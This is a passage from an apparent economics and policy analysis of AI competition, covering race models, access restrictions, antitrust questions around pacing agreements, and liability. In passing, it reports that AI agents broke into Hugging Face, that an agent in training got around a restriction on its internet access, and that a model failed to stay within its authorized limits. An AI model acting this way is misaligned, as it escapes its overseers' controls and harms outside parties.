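| Three labs, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes three labs devote half their computing to capability. He therefore assumes a fast race and works out what could explain it. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the desire to get ahead accounts, on average, for less than half the difference between racing and a common rule. The rest comes from labs ignoring the risk they pose to each other.

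In the model, safety spending is also less effective when labs can respond to it. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would put all the rest into capability and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would be 4% if a common rule also controlled the labs' speed.

The two papers differ on what one cautious company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company that credibly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too, which may leave them all better off. In Gan's example, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, an improvement about a quarter as large as that from a common rule. Gan also shows that rivals may speed up in response to slight restraint.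 With three labs, this happens when the prize is less than three times what each lab keeps even if it loses.

Secrecy also has mixed effects. Information made the race more dangerous in most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases. But Gan describes a 2026 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to sustain a slower pace, because neither can tell whether the other is still holding back.

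None of these results shows that a monopolist would be safe enough. In Gan's model, the labs earn nothing from customers during the race, and the common rule counts only the labs' own losses. If the rule also counted harm to everyone else, the best pace would be even slower.

### When companies wait for each other

Rivalry can also make companies too slow to release a model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can each release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. Nobody knows whether the systems are safe. A release reveals whether they are, and a company can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe.

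The analysis starts with a single company, which releases at the right time for society if it pays for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. The seller in the running example earns 1,600 before fixed costs while its customers gain 800, so it receives two thirds of the benefit. It would release at the right time if it also had to pay for two thirds of the harm, and could release too early if it paid for less.

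When two companies compete, the first to release gains a lasting advantage because user data improves its model and customers who have built their work around it find it hard to leave. Both may therefore release early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because if one is safe, the other probably is too, so a company that waits can expect to face an established rival. A company may also release early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues describe as a fear of missing out.

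But similar systems also let a company learn from its rival's experience. If private tests reveal little, each company would like the other to release first and show whether the technology is safe. In the model, companies release too early when the initial chance that a system is unsafe is low. When that chance is higher, there are too few early releases, and when it is higher still, neither company would release early even if they cooperated.

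"Too few" here means fewer than would maximize the companies' joint profit. If a disaster would do great harm to society, it is usually best if neither company releases early, so their reluctance helps. The model also assumes that withdrawing a system stops the harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has already helped someone release a virus.

### Evidence from other industries

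Studies of other industries have found effects in both directions. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examined American nuclear power after states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that kept the profit from any extra electricity. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes at these reactors with changes over the same period at reactors that utilities kept, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

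A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so the new owners had a commercial reason to prevent many of the faults that worry regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also kept inspecting every plant. The closest parallel in AI is a fault that interrupts a paying customer's work. Major accidents are too rare for the study to show whether their probability changed. The new owners were also not racing each other to launch an untested reactor.

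Vehicle emissions tests are closer to the problem of external safety, because drivers want their cars to pass while other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more local competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Competition improved the service for drivers, but partly through illegal leniency. The state limited the price of a test, so facilities had fewer legal ways to attract customers. AI developers can also compete on price and quality, which may weaken the pressure to be lenient.

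A similar pressure could affect a developer's safeguards, since a customer whose request the model refuses may try another model. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic was telling customers that its new models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions. If the earlier safeguards mostly blocked harmless questions, the change improved the product without harming anyone else. If they also blocked dangerous ones, Anthropic was competing the way a lenient test center does. The number of interventions alone doesn't show which was the case.

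Banking offers evidence on whether thin profits encourage risk. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) studied large American bank holding companies as deregulation exposed them to more competition in the 1970s and 1980s. Keeley measured market power by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more market power held more capital to absorb losses and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. Keeley argues that owners take fewer risks when they have a valuable banking license to lose, and that competition made licenses less valuable. Good management may also raise a bank's market value and lower its risk, so market power may not explain the whole difference.

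Deposit insurance made the problem worse because it left most depositors with little reason to avoid a risky bank. People outside an AI sale also bear losses without being able to discipline the seller. But a bank only has to avoid its own failure to protect its license, so it would need another reason to prevent harm that leaves its business intact.

Rivalry thus seems safest when failures cost the company sales, as at the nuclear plants, and most dangerous when customers want the unsafe service, as at the test centers.

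### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the tests and safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed it to pausing if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment and introduced public goals for safety against which the company grades itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others continued.

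Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead. This resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose safety depends on how far ahead it is. Kaplan's explanation is direct evidence that rivals influenced the policy, but it does not show whether Anthropic would have honored the old commitment or whether its models became less safe after the change.

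Later that year, both OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

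OpenAI went further in September, when an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision to drop the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

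These decisions contradict the simplest model of the race, in which a developer never slows down alone. The developers may have expected another incident to cause them large losses, including from lawsuits, new regulation and a lower share price. Their executives may also have cared about the public. The pauses followed visible failures, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do about a danger that nobody outside the company had noticed.

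Most of the pauses were also partial. Anthropic decided not to release a model it calls "Model 2", which appears to be stronger than its best released model, but it was not slowing development broadly (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A model that stays inside the company can still help to build its successor, so withholding it from customers may not put the company far behind its rivals. Nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved without rivals. A monopolist might have paused for longer, or it might have faced less pressure to pause at all.

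In *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) report on Anthropic's prospectus, which they reviewed before the company made it public. Anthropic says new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, and it calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". If Anthropic delayed training, its next model would come later, and it could lose sales to rivals that kept releasing theirs.

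Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow the frontier on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. He also points to its claim that it will lose to rivals unless it can use its models to improve their successors. That kind of development could move faster than the company's safeguards, a possibility it acknowledges elsewhere in the filing.

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any developer's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It expects that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In the two-developer game, shared losses like these weakened the reward for care, because a careful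 company could still suffer from its rival's disaster.

A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely the risks it lists are, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, saying that long lists are common. The filing shows that Anthropic's lawyers consider delay and competition material to its business, but not how the company weighs them when deciding whether a model is ready.

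Anthropic also tells investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI, but concedes that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain. It did not disclose how much it spends. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in one sample week in July. Gan assumed that racing labs devote about 9% of their research computing to safety. A single week can't show whether rivalry reduces the share. Weekly figures from several developers, covering the months before and after a competitor's major release, would be a much better test.

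## When is restricting or slowing AI for safety a restraint on competition?

A developer that pauses training or keeps a model off the market sells less than it could. So does the single seller in the running example, and economists count the sales it forgoes as a loss to society. Rivals that agree to hold back together are jointly limiting output, as a cartel does. Yet holding back may also be the right response to a dangerous model.

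Under American law, a company acting alone is generally free to choose its customers, unless it turns some away to gain or keep a monopoly. Agreements between competitors face closer scrutiny under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade.

### Restricted access to Mythos Preview and Astra

In 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses the model to find security weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Anthropic called the model far more capable than any publicly available system, and members share sensitive technical information and best practices.

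The safety argument is that attackers could use the same model to find the same weaknesses, so defenders need time to fix them first. But membership is also commercially valuable, because a security company with access may find flaws that a competitor without it misses. AI Central cites an April analysis in ProMarket, which argued that the arrangement could violate section 1 and that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access.

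By June, Anthropic had opened two later models in the family, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to the public. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the American government then imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access, and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic at the end of the month. Opening a successor so soon suggests that Anthropic wasn't only trying to keep its best models scarce, but the timing isn't conclusive, because sellers sometimes start with the customers who will pay most and widen access later.

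OpenAI restricted features as well as customers. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, and OpenAI plans to expand access with less restrictive safeguards through a program called Daybreak. A company that writes ordinary software can therefore buy Astra, while one that tests networks for weaknesses may need OpenAI's approval to use it for that work.

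### Screening buyers or raising the price

Suppose each of the 80 buyers in the running example wants one unit. Ten of them, spread evenly over the demand curve, would each use it to cause harm of 300 to other people. The table compares raising the price with refusing to serve those ten.

| | Buyers served | Gains to buyers and seller | Harm to strangers | Total gains after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
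| Open access at a price of 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Price of 60, no screening | 40 | 2,400 | 1,500 | 900 |
| Price of 60, harmful buyers refused | 35 | 2,100 | 0 | 2,100 |
| Price of 20, harmful buyers refused | 70 | 2,800 | 0 | 2,800 |

Charging 60 is better than open access, but it excludes 35 harmless buyers and only five of the ten harmful ones. Screening excludes all ten harmful buyers and no harmless ones.

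Screening would also reduce the seller's profit before fixed costs from 1,600 to 1,400, because at a price of 60 the seller would lose five paying customers. It would have no reason to change its price, because the refused buyers are spread evenly over the demand curve. By contrast, a seller that restricts access to raise the price expects to earn more from the customers who remain.

Lost sales alone don't prove that a restriction is about safety. If the seller refused five harmless companies because they competed with its own products, it would give up the same 200 now in the hope of earning more later, and strangers would be no safer. Whom the seller refuses therefore matters too. OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor followed a change in Cursor's ownership, whereas Astra's refusals depend on what a customer asks the model to do.

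### Screening errors and costs

Real screening lets some dangerous customers in and keeps some harmless ones out. At a price of 20, the average buyer gains 40 from access. Refusing a harmless buyer therefore loses 40, while refusing a harmful one saves 260, the harm of 300 minus that buyer's own gain. If errors are unrelated to how much buyers value access, then

total gains = 200 + 2,600 × share of harmful buyers refused − 2,800 × share of harmless buyers refused

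A screen that catches 80% of harmful buyers and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones yields 2,000. One that catches 50% and wrongly refuses 40% yields 380, less than simply charging 60. The cost of screening must also be subtracted, so perfect screening is better than a price of 60 only if checking all the buyers costs less than 1,900.

Screening achieves little if refused customers can get the same help elsewhere. If all ten harmful buyers switched to an open-weight model and did just as much damage, total gains would be −200, not counting what those ten gained from the other model. That is worse than open access. A safety restriction is therefore easier to justify while the restricted model can do things that freely available models cannot.

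A short list of approved customers, as in Project Glasswing, keeps out most of the dangerous customers but also prevents a lot of useful work. If the seller in the example admitted only the ten harmless buyers who valued access most, total gains would be about 740, less than at a price of 60 with no screening. But suppose each harmful buyer caused harm of 3,000 instead of 300, and broader screening missed one of the ten harmful buyers. Total gains under broader screening would then be −160, so the short list would be much better. An extremely dangerous model can justify a restriction that would look anticompetitive for an ordinary one.

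Removing a dangerous feature may work better than excluding customers. If all the harm came from one feature that each buyer valued at 2, the seller could drop it and serve everyone who still wanted access. At a price of 20, total gains would be about 3,040, more than under perfect screening. OpenAI's approach to Astra has this advantage, as long as attackers can't get around the refusals.

Wrongly refusing a defender can be especially harmful. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Hugging Face tried to use Claude to analyze an attack by OpenAI's agents, but the model's limits on cybersecurity work interfered. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM instead. In the numerical example, refusing a defender whose work would save strangers 500 loses 540 on average, about twice as much as admitting a harmful buyer. Developers therefore need a quick way to verify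 defenders and correct mistakes.

These examples suggest that a regulator should ask a developer that restricts access to explain what harm it expects, why a narrower restriction wouldn't work and what would lead it to widen access. The developer should also apply the same rules to its business partners as to their competitors. If Anthropic admitted one security company to Glasswing and refused an equally trustworthy rival that did the same work, safety would be a poor explanation for the difference.

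### Why a joint slowdown can help or harm

An agreement between rivals is harder to judge than one company's restriction. Suppose two developers could each release a better model this year by spending an extra 300. Neither wants to wait alone, because it would lose customers to the other. The improvement is worth 1,000, and competition passes all of that value on to customers. If the developers agree to wait a year, they save a total of 600 and customers lose 1,000. If the models are harmless, society is 400 worse off. The agreement works like a cartel's output cut, except that customers get a worse product instead of fewer units.

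Now suppose the models have a 5% chance of causing harm of 10,000 to strangers, and a year of testing would remove that risk. Waiting prevents an expected harm of 500, so society is 100 better off, before the cost of testing. The developers still save 600 and customers still lose 1,000, just as they would under a cartel, so we can't tell from those amounts whether the delay is a remedy for a race or a cartel.

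In the earlier race between two developers, both also earned more when both were careful. So companies' willingness to sign a profitable agreement doesn't prove either that they are acting in bad faith or that they care about safety.

The answer depends on whether the delay makes the models safer. If the developers in the example did no testing during the year, they would release equally dangerous models a year later, and most of the benefit would be lost. A convincing agreement would name a specific danger, require work to reduce it and end when a model passed an agreed test. An agreement that covered harmless products, set prices or had no end date would look much more like a cartel.

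Outside inspection alone doesn't distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel, because a cartel also needs to catch members that cheat. The American Conservative compares Amodei's call for companies to verify each other's commitments with railroad cartels that wanted published rates to detect secret discounts. But an outside evaluator could confirm that a developer had met a safety rule without revealing its prices, customers or release dates to its rivals. This would make the safety promise believable while giving the companies little help in coordinating their sales.

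### The pacing proposal and the Buist lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, his two main reasons were that developers were using AI to build better AI too fast for safety research to keep up, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown existing safeguards were inadequate. He proposed slowing development rather than stopping it. Independent evaluators would first get ongoing, employee-like access to developers' internal systems. The companies would then coordinate on the pace of progress, and finally governments would cooperate globally.

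Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with his call for a slower pace.

Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for an exemption. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared this to safety cooperation between airlines, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports.

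Three days after Lehane's statement, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the case, Buist v. Anthropic PBC. The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide and seek an injunction and treble damages, meaning three times any loss they can prove.

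Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety but object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". The plaintiffs also trace the coordination to July, when the leading developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

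The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and contains no internal documents, so the alleged agreement may be hard to prove. Executives can agree that an industry should slow down without committing their companies to do so. The plaintiffs must also separate the effects of any agreement from decisions that each company made alone. For example, OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed internal safety tests, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the plaintiffs sued. Evidence that the companies had discussed release dates or limits on training would make the case much stronger.

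### Safety as a defense in American and European law

American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without studying their effects in detail. They judge many others under the rule of reason, which means deciding whether an agreement does more to promote competition or to suppress it.

The leading case on safety as a defense is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's ethics code prohibited members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the prediction was correct. Under the rule of reason, competitors may argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

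An agreement between developers to test each other's models can fit within this rule, because it can help each of them find faults and sell a more reliable service while they still compete. An agreement to delay stronger models because racing is dangerous is much closer to the engineers' argument. The Buist plaintiffs say that the law does not let rivals decide "that competition is too dangerous".

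The rule of reason therefore fits customer safety better than external safety. A developer can present customer safety as a quality improvement that helps it compete. That argument is harder to make for protecting a hospital's patients from someone else's use of the model, even if the benefit to patients is much larger. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the 1978 decision arguably prevents agencies from weighing such benefits against a loss of competition, and that they lack the expertise to do so anyway.

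European law provides a more explicit way to weigh benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but its third paragraph allows an exception if the companies can show that an agreement meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
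- It restricts competition no more than is necessary.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2023 European regulation on joint research and development, which states that cooperation is most likely to help when companies contribute complementary skills. Consumers can then benefit from better products, lower prices or quicker launches. Joint research on how to test models fits this reasoning well, but a slowdown deliberately delays launches.

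The second condition is the hardest to meet for external safety. In the two-developer example, customers lose 1,000 from the delay while the public avoids an expected harm of 500. If customers make up a tenth of the people at risk, they get only 50 of that benefit. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow wider social benefits to count for sustainability agreements, but only when the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the market. The argument would be stronger for a catastrophe that threatened everyone, because the delay would then protect all the customers. But the companies would still have to show that the delay reduced the risk and that a narrower agreement would not have been enough.

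### The state of American guidance

In 2000, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on how they judged cooperation between competitors, including safety zones for agreements they were unlikely to challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 they began a public inquiry into a replacement and took comments until May. According to AI Central, they had issued nothing by July.

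A general safety zone may not help frontier developers. For example, the International Center for Law & Economics recommended in the inquiry a market-share threshold of 25% for joint research. Du estimates that OpenAI alone had 34% of the market in early 2026, so any agreement that included OpenAI would exceed the threshold.

Officials have been skeptical of an exemption for AI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law was flexible enough and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

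Woodward also alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which both agencies said that companies were unlikely to cause antitrust problems by sharing technical information about threats. The statement is a useful guide for developers that want to warn each other about a new way to steal a model's parameters. It provides much less support for agreements about when to train or release models, because it covers technical details rather than output or business plans.

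A developer that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection opposed a formal exemption, and several favored guidance or business review letters. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research partial protection, according to Holland & Knight, but probably not enough for a pacing agreement.

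### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed an exemption before Amodei published his essay. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, announced it on 23 July and presented it mainly as a defense against foreign companies that copy American models. But the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), covers a much wider range of dangers, including help with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI.

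The bill contains two exemptions. The first would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. Before a joint delay, they would have to give the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction, but they would not need approval.

If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that its exclusive purpose was to reduce the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of its action serving other purposes. This is a demanding test for a pacing agreement. In the two-developer example, the companies save 600 by waiting, so a plaintiff would argue that saving money was part of the purpose. The developers might answer that the saving was only a side effect, and the outcome would probably depend on their internal documents.

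The bill's exemption for sharing information explicitly rules out price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and exchanges of price information, but its second exemption does not. Senator Adam Schiff's office quotes a supporter who says safeguards against such behavior would remain "fully intact". The second exemption does not explicitly permit price-fixing, since it covers only delays and other limits on AI. But a joint limit on release can raise prices even if companies never discuss them, and the lack of an explicit prohibition makes it less clear what the exemption allows.

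The exemption for joint delays also leaves out the effect on customers. The attorney general could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. But if the companies sincerely wanted to reduce a small risk and their agreement reduced it slightly, the attorney general could not defeat the exemption by showing that the harm to customers far outweighed that benefit. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and would keep the notices secret. Secrecy could prevent attackers from learning about a weakness, but it would make it harder for customers and smaller competitors to discover an unjustified agreement.

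Representative Bob Latta made a similar proposal in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense policy bill.

### Do developers need an exemption?

Supporters argue that companies will avoid useful cooperation if they fear a lawsuit. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill for this reason. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked for clearer guidance in 2024, so its interest in the problem predates the pacing essay.

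Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, replies that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work, so no exemption is necessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for coordination under existing law than the debate suggests. OpenAI's decision to begin working with its rivals without a waiver supports their view, at least for some kinds of cooperation.

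But the Buist lawsuit shows that reassurance from officials has limits. A business review letter describes what the Justice Department intends to do, but it does not stop customers from suing. Only Congress can remove that risk, so a statutory exemption protects developers better than guidance does. It is also more dangerous for customers, who could lose their main legal remedy if the companies misused the exemption.

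The plaintiffs argue that each company should respond to the race problem by slowing down on its own. This would avoid any agreement, but it may not be enough. In the race models, a company that expects its rivals to keep going has less reason to stop, and in Gan's example, one cautious lab among three reduced the risk far less than a common rule did.

A law requiring every developer to take the same precautions would address the race without a private agreement. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection prefers this approach, arguing that developers have shown they lack the right incentives. Supporters of voluntary pacing can reply that legislation may come too late. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the developers' calls and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could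 not rush AI legislation.

### Would a slowdown protect the largest developers?

The American Conservative argues that pacing would let the leading companies cut their enormous training costs without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have also asked whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

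Safety rules can have the same effect through fixed costs. Suppose a rule costs every developer 500 a year, however much it sells. The single seller in the running example could pay this from its 1,600 profit, but a newcomer with a profit of 400 would have to leave the market. The remaining company might support the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making the requirements depend on a company's size. For example, the proposed Frontier Act would base audits on a developer's revenue and resources. But a size threshold doesn't rule out a cartel. The American Conservative points out that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees from his Depression-era plan for trade associations that would keep prices high.

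A better reply to the charge that a slowdown would entrench the leading developers is that it could weaken them. Open-weight models trail theirs by about four months. If the leaders paused for that long while everyone else continued, customers would soon have close substitutes and the leaders would have to cut their prices.

A pause protects the leaders' profits mainly if it also holds back the companies behind them. Amodei wants regulation to cover American frontier developers that refuse to cooperate, and Tom's Hardware reports that he also wrote in his essay that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Critics can reasonably see a commercial interest in this. But a pause that left out other developers might not make anyone safer, because a follower could release the same dangerous capability a few months later, and nobody could recall an open-weight model once people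 had copied it.

Covering smaller rivals is therefore consistent with both motives, and the grounds for restricting them are better evidence of motive. If a rule restricted any model that testing showed could help an attacker break into a hospital, and allowed the release of the rest, newcomers would have a way into the market. A rule that restricted open-weight models as a class would protect closed developers from their cheapest competitors even when their competitors' models were harmless.

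## Which policies correct which failure?

A single seller of AI access provides too little access even when the service is safe, and it has no commercial reason to protect people who aren't its customers. A policy aimed at one of these problems can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### Five policies in the running example

As before, each unit of access does 40 of harm to strangers unless the seller makes it safer, and reducing that harm by s costs s²/40 per unit. Total gains are highest when the seller reduces the harm by 20 per unit and sells 50 units. In the table, total gains combine those of buyers, the seller and strangers, plus any money the government collects.

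| Policy | Harm prevented per unit | Units sold | Profit before fixed costs | Total gains after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Price cap of 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge equal to the remaining harm | 20 | 25 | 625 | 937.5 |
| Safety standard of 20 | 20 | 35 | 1,225 | 1,137.5 |
| Safety standard of 20 and price cap of 50 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

The price cap alone ends the restriction on sales, but the extra units are as dangerous as the rest, and the harm cancels all the gains. Even a cap of 50 would leave total gains at 750, less than with no policy.

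The charge leads the seller to choose the right level of safety, because preventing a unit of harm saves it a payment of 1. But each unit sold now costs the seller 50 (20 for supply, 10 for safety and 20 for the charge), so it raises its price to 75 and sells half of the efficient amount. A lower charge would restrict sales less but also produce less safety. The best compromise is a charge of about 57% of the remaining harm, which yields only about 999.

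The standard produces the same safety as the full charge without making the seller pay for the harm that remains, so the price rises only to 65. A price cap of 50 then raises sales to the efficient level. The regulator doesn't have to compromise between safety and output because it has a separate instrument for each.

The regulator doesn't have to set the cap exactly, because with the standard in place, any cap between 35 and 65 improves on the standard alone. But the cap also has to be high enough for the seller to cover training costs. If training cost 1,100, a seller limited to a price of 50 would not train the model, and the lowest workable cap would be about 54.

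Strangers would prefer the standard without the cap, because the cap raises sales from 35 units to 50 and increases their harm from 700 to 1,000. The cap is still efficient because buyers gain more than strangers and the seller together lose.

### Barnett's rule for a single charge

Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly*, adjusted the usual pollution tax to allow for market power. His rule follows from two conditions. If a unit costs c to supply and does h of harm, the efficient price is P = c + h. A single seller that faces a charge of t per unit sells until its revenue from one more unit equals its cost:

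P − P/elasticity = c + t

The term P/elasticity is the revenue the seller loses by lowering its price on the units it was already selling. Since c = P − h at the efficient price, the best charge is

t = h − P/elasticity

The first term makes the seller pay for the harm, and the second offsets its incentive to restrict sales. With the safety standard in place, the remaining harm is 20, the efficient price is 50 and the elasticity at that price is 1. The best charge is therefore 20 − 50, or −30, so the government should pay the seller 30 for each unit.

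The subsidy would lead to the same sales as a price cap of 50 but distribute the gains very differently. The seller would earn 2,500 before fixed costs, including 1,500 from taxpayers. It would be hard to persuade voters to pay a monopolist to sell more of a service that harms third parties.

*A Pricing Mechanism to Jointly Mitigate Market Power and Environmental Externalities* (2021) proposes a similar scheme for electricity. Producers pay a tax for the pollution damage they add and receive a subsidy for the consumer surplus they add. In the running example, the tax would be 20 per unit and the subsidy 50, again a net payment of 30. An electricity market operator can observe each producer's output and estimate the damage from its pollution. An AI regulator can count tokens, but it has no comparable measure of the harm they cause.

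### Liability

Courts can sometimes do a regulator's job. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, which works like the charge in the table. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care, which works like the safety standard. If the seller in the example can pay damages in full, total gains are 937.5 under strict liability and 1,137.5 under negligence. Gains are lower under strict liability because it raises the seller's price further.

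*Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) found the same pattern for defective products whose buyers underestimate the danger. Strict liability is best when sellers have no market power, but negligence is better when they have enough of it. If market power is greater still, it may be best to have no liability at all, because the increase in output may more than make up for sellers choosing the wrong level of safety.

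*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that the case for holding companies liable for harm to buyers is weak for many products, because a company that sells unsafe goods may lose customers anyway. This argument is weaker for an AI model whose rare failures customers can't observe, and it doesn't apply to harm to people who aren't customers, because they can't stop buying the product.

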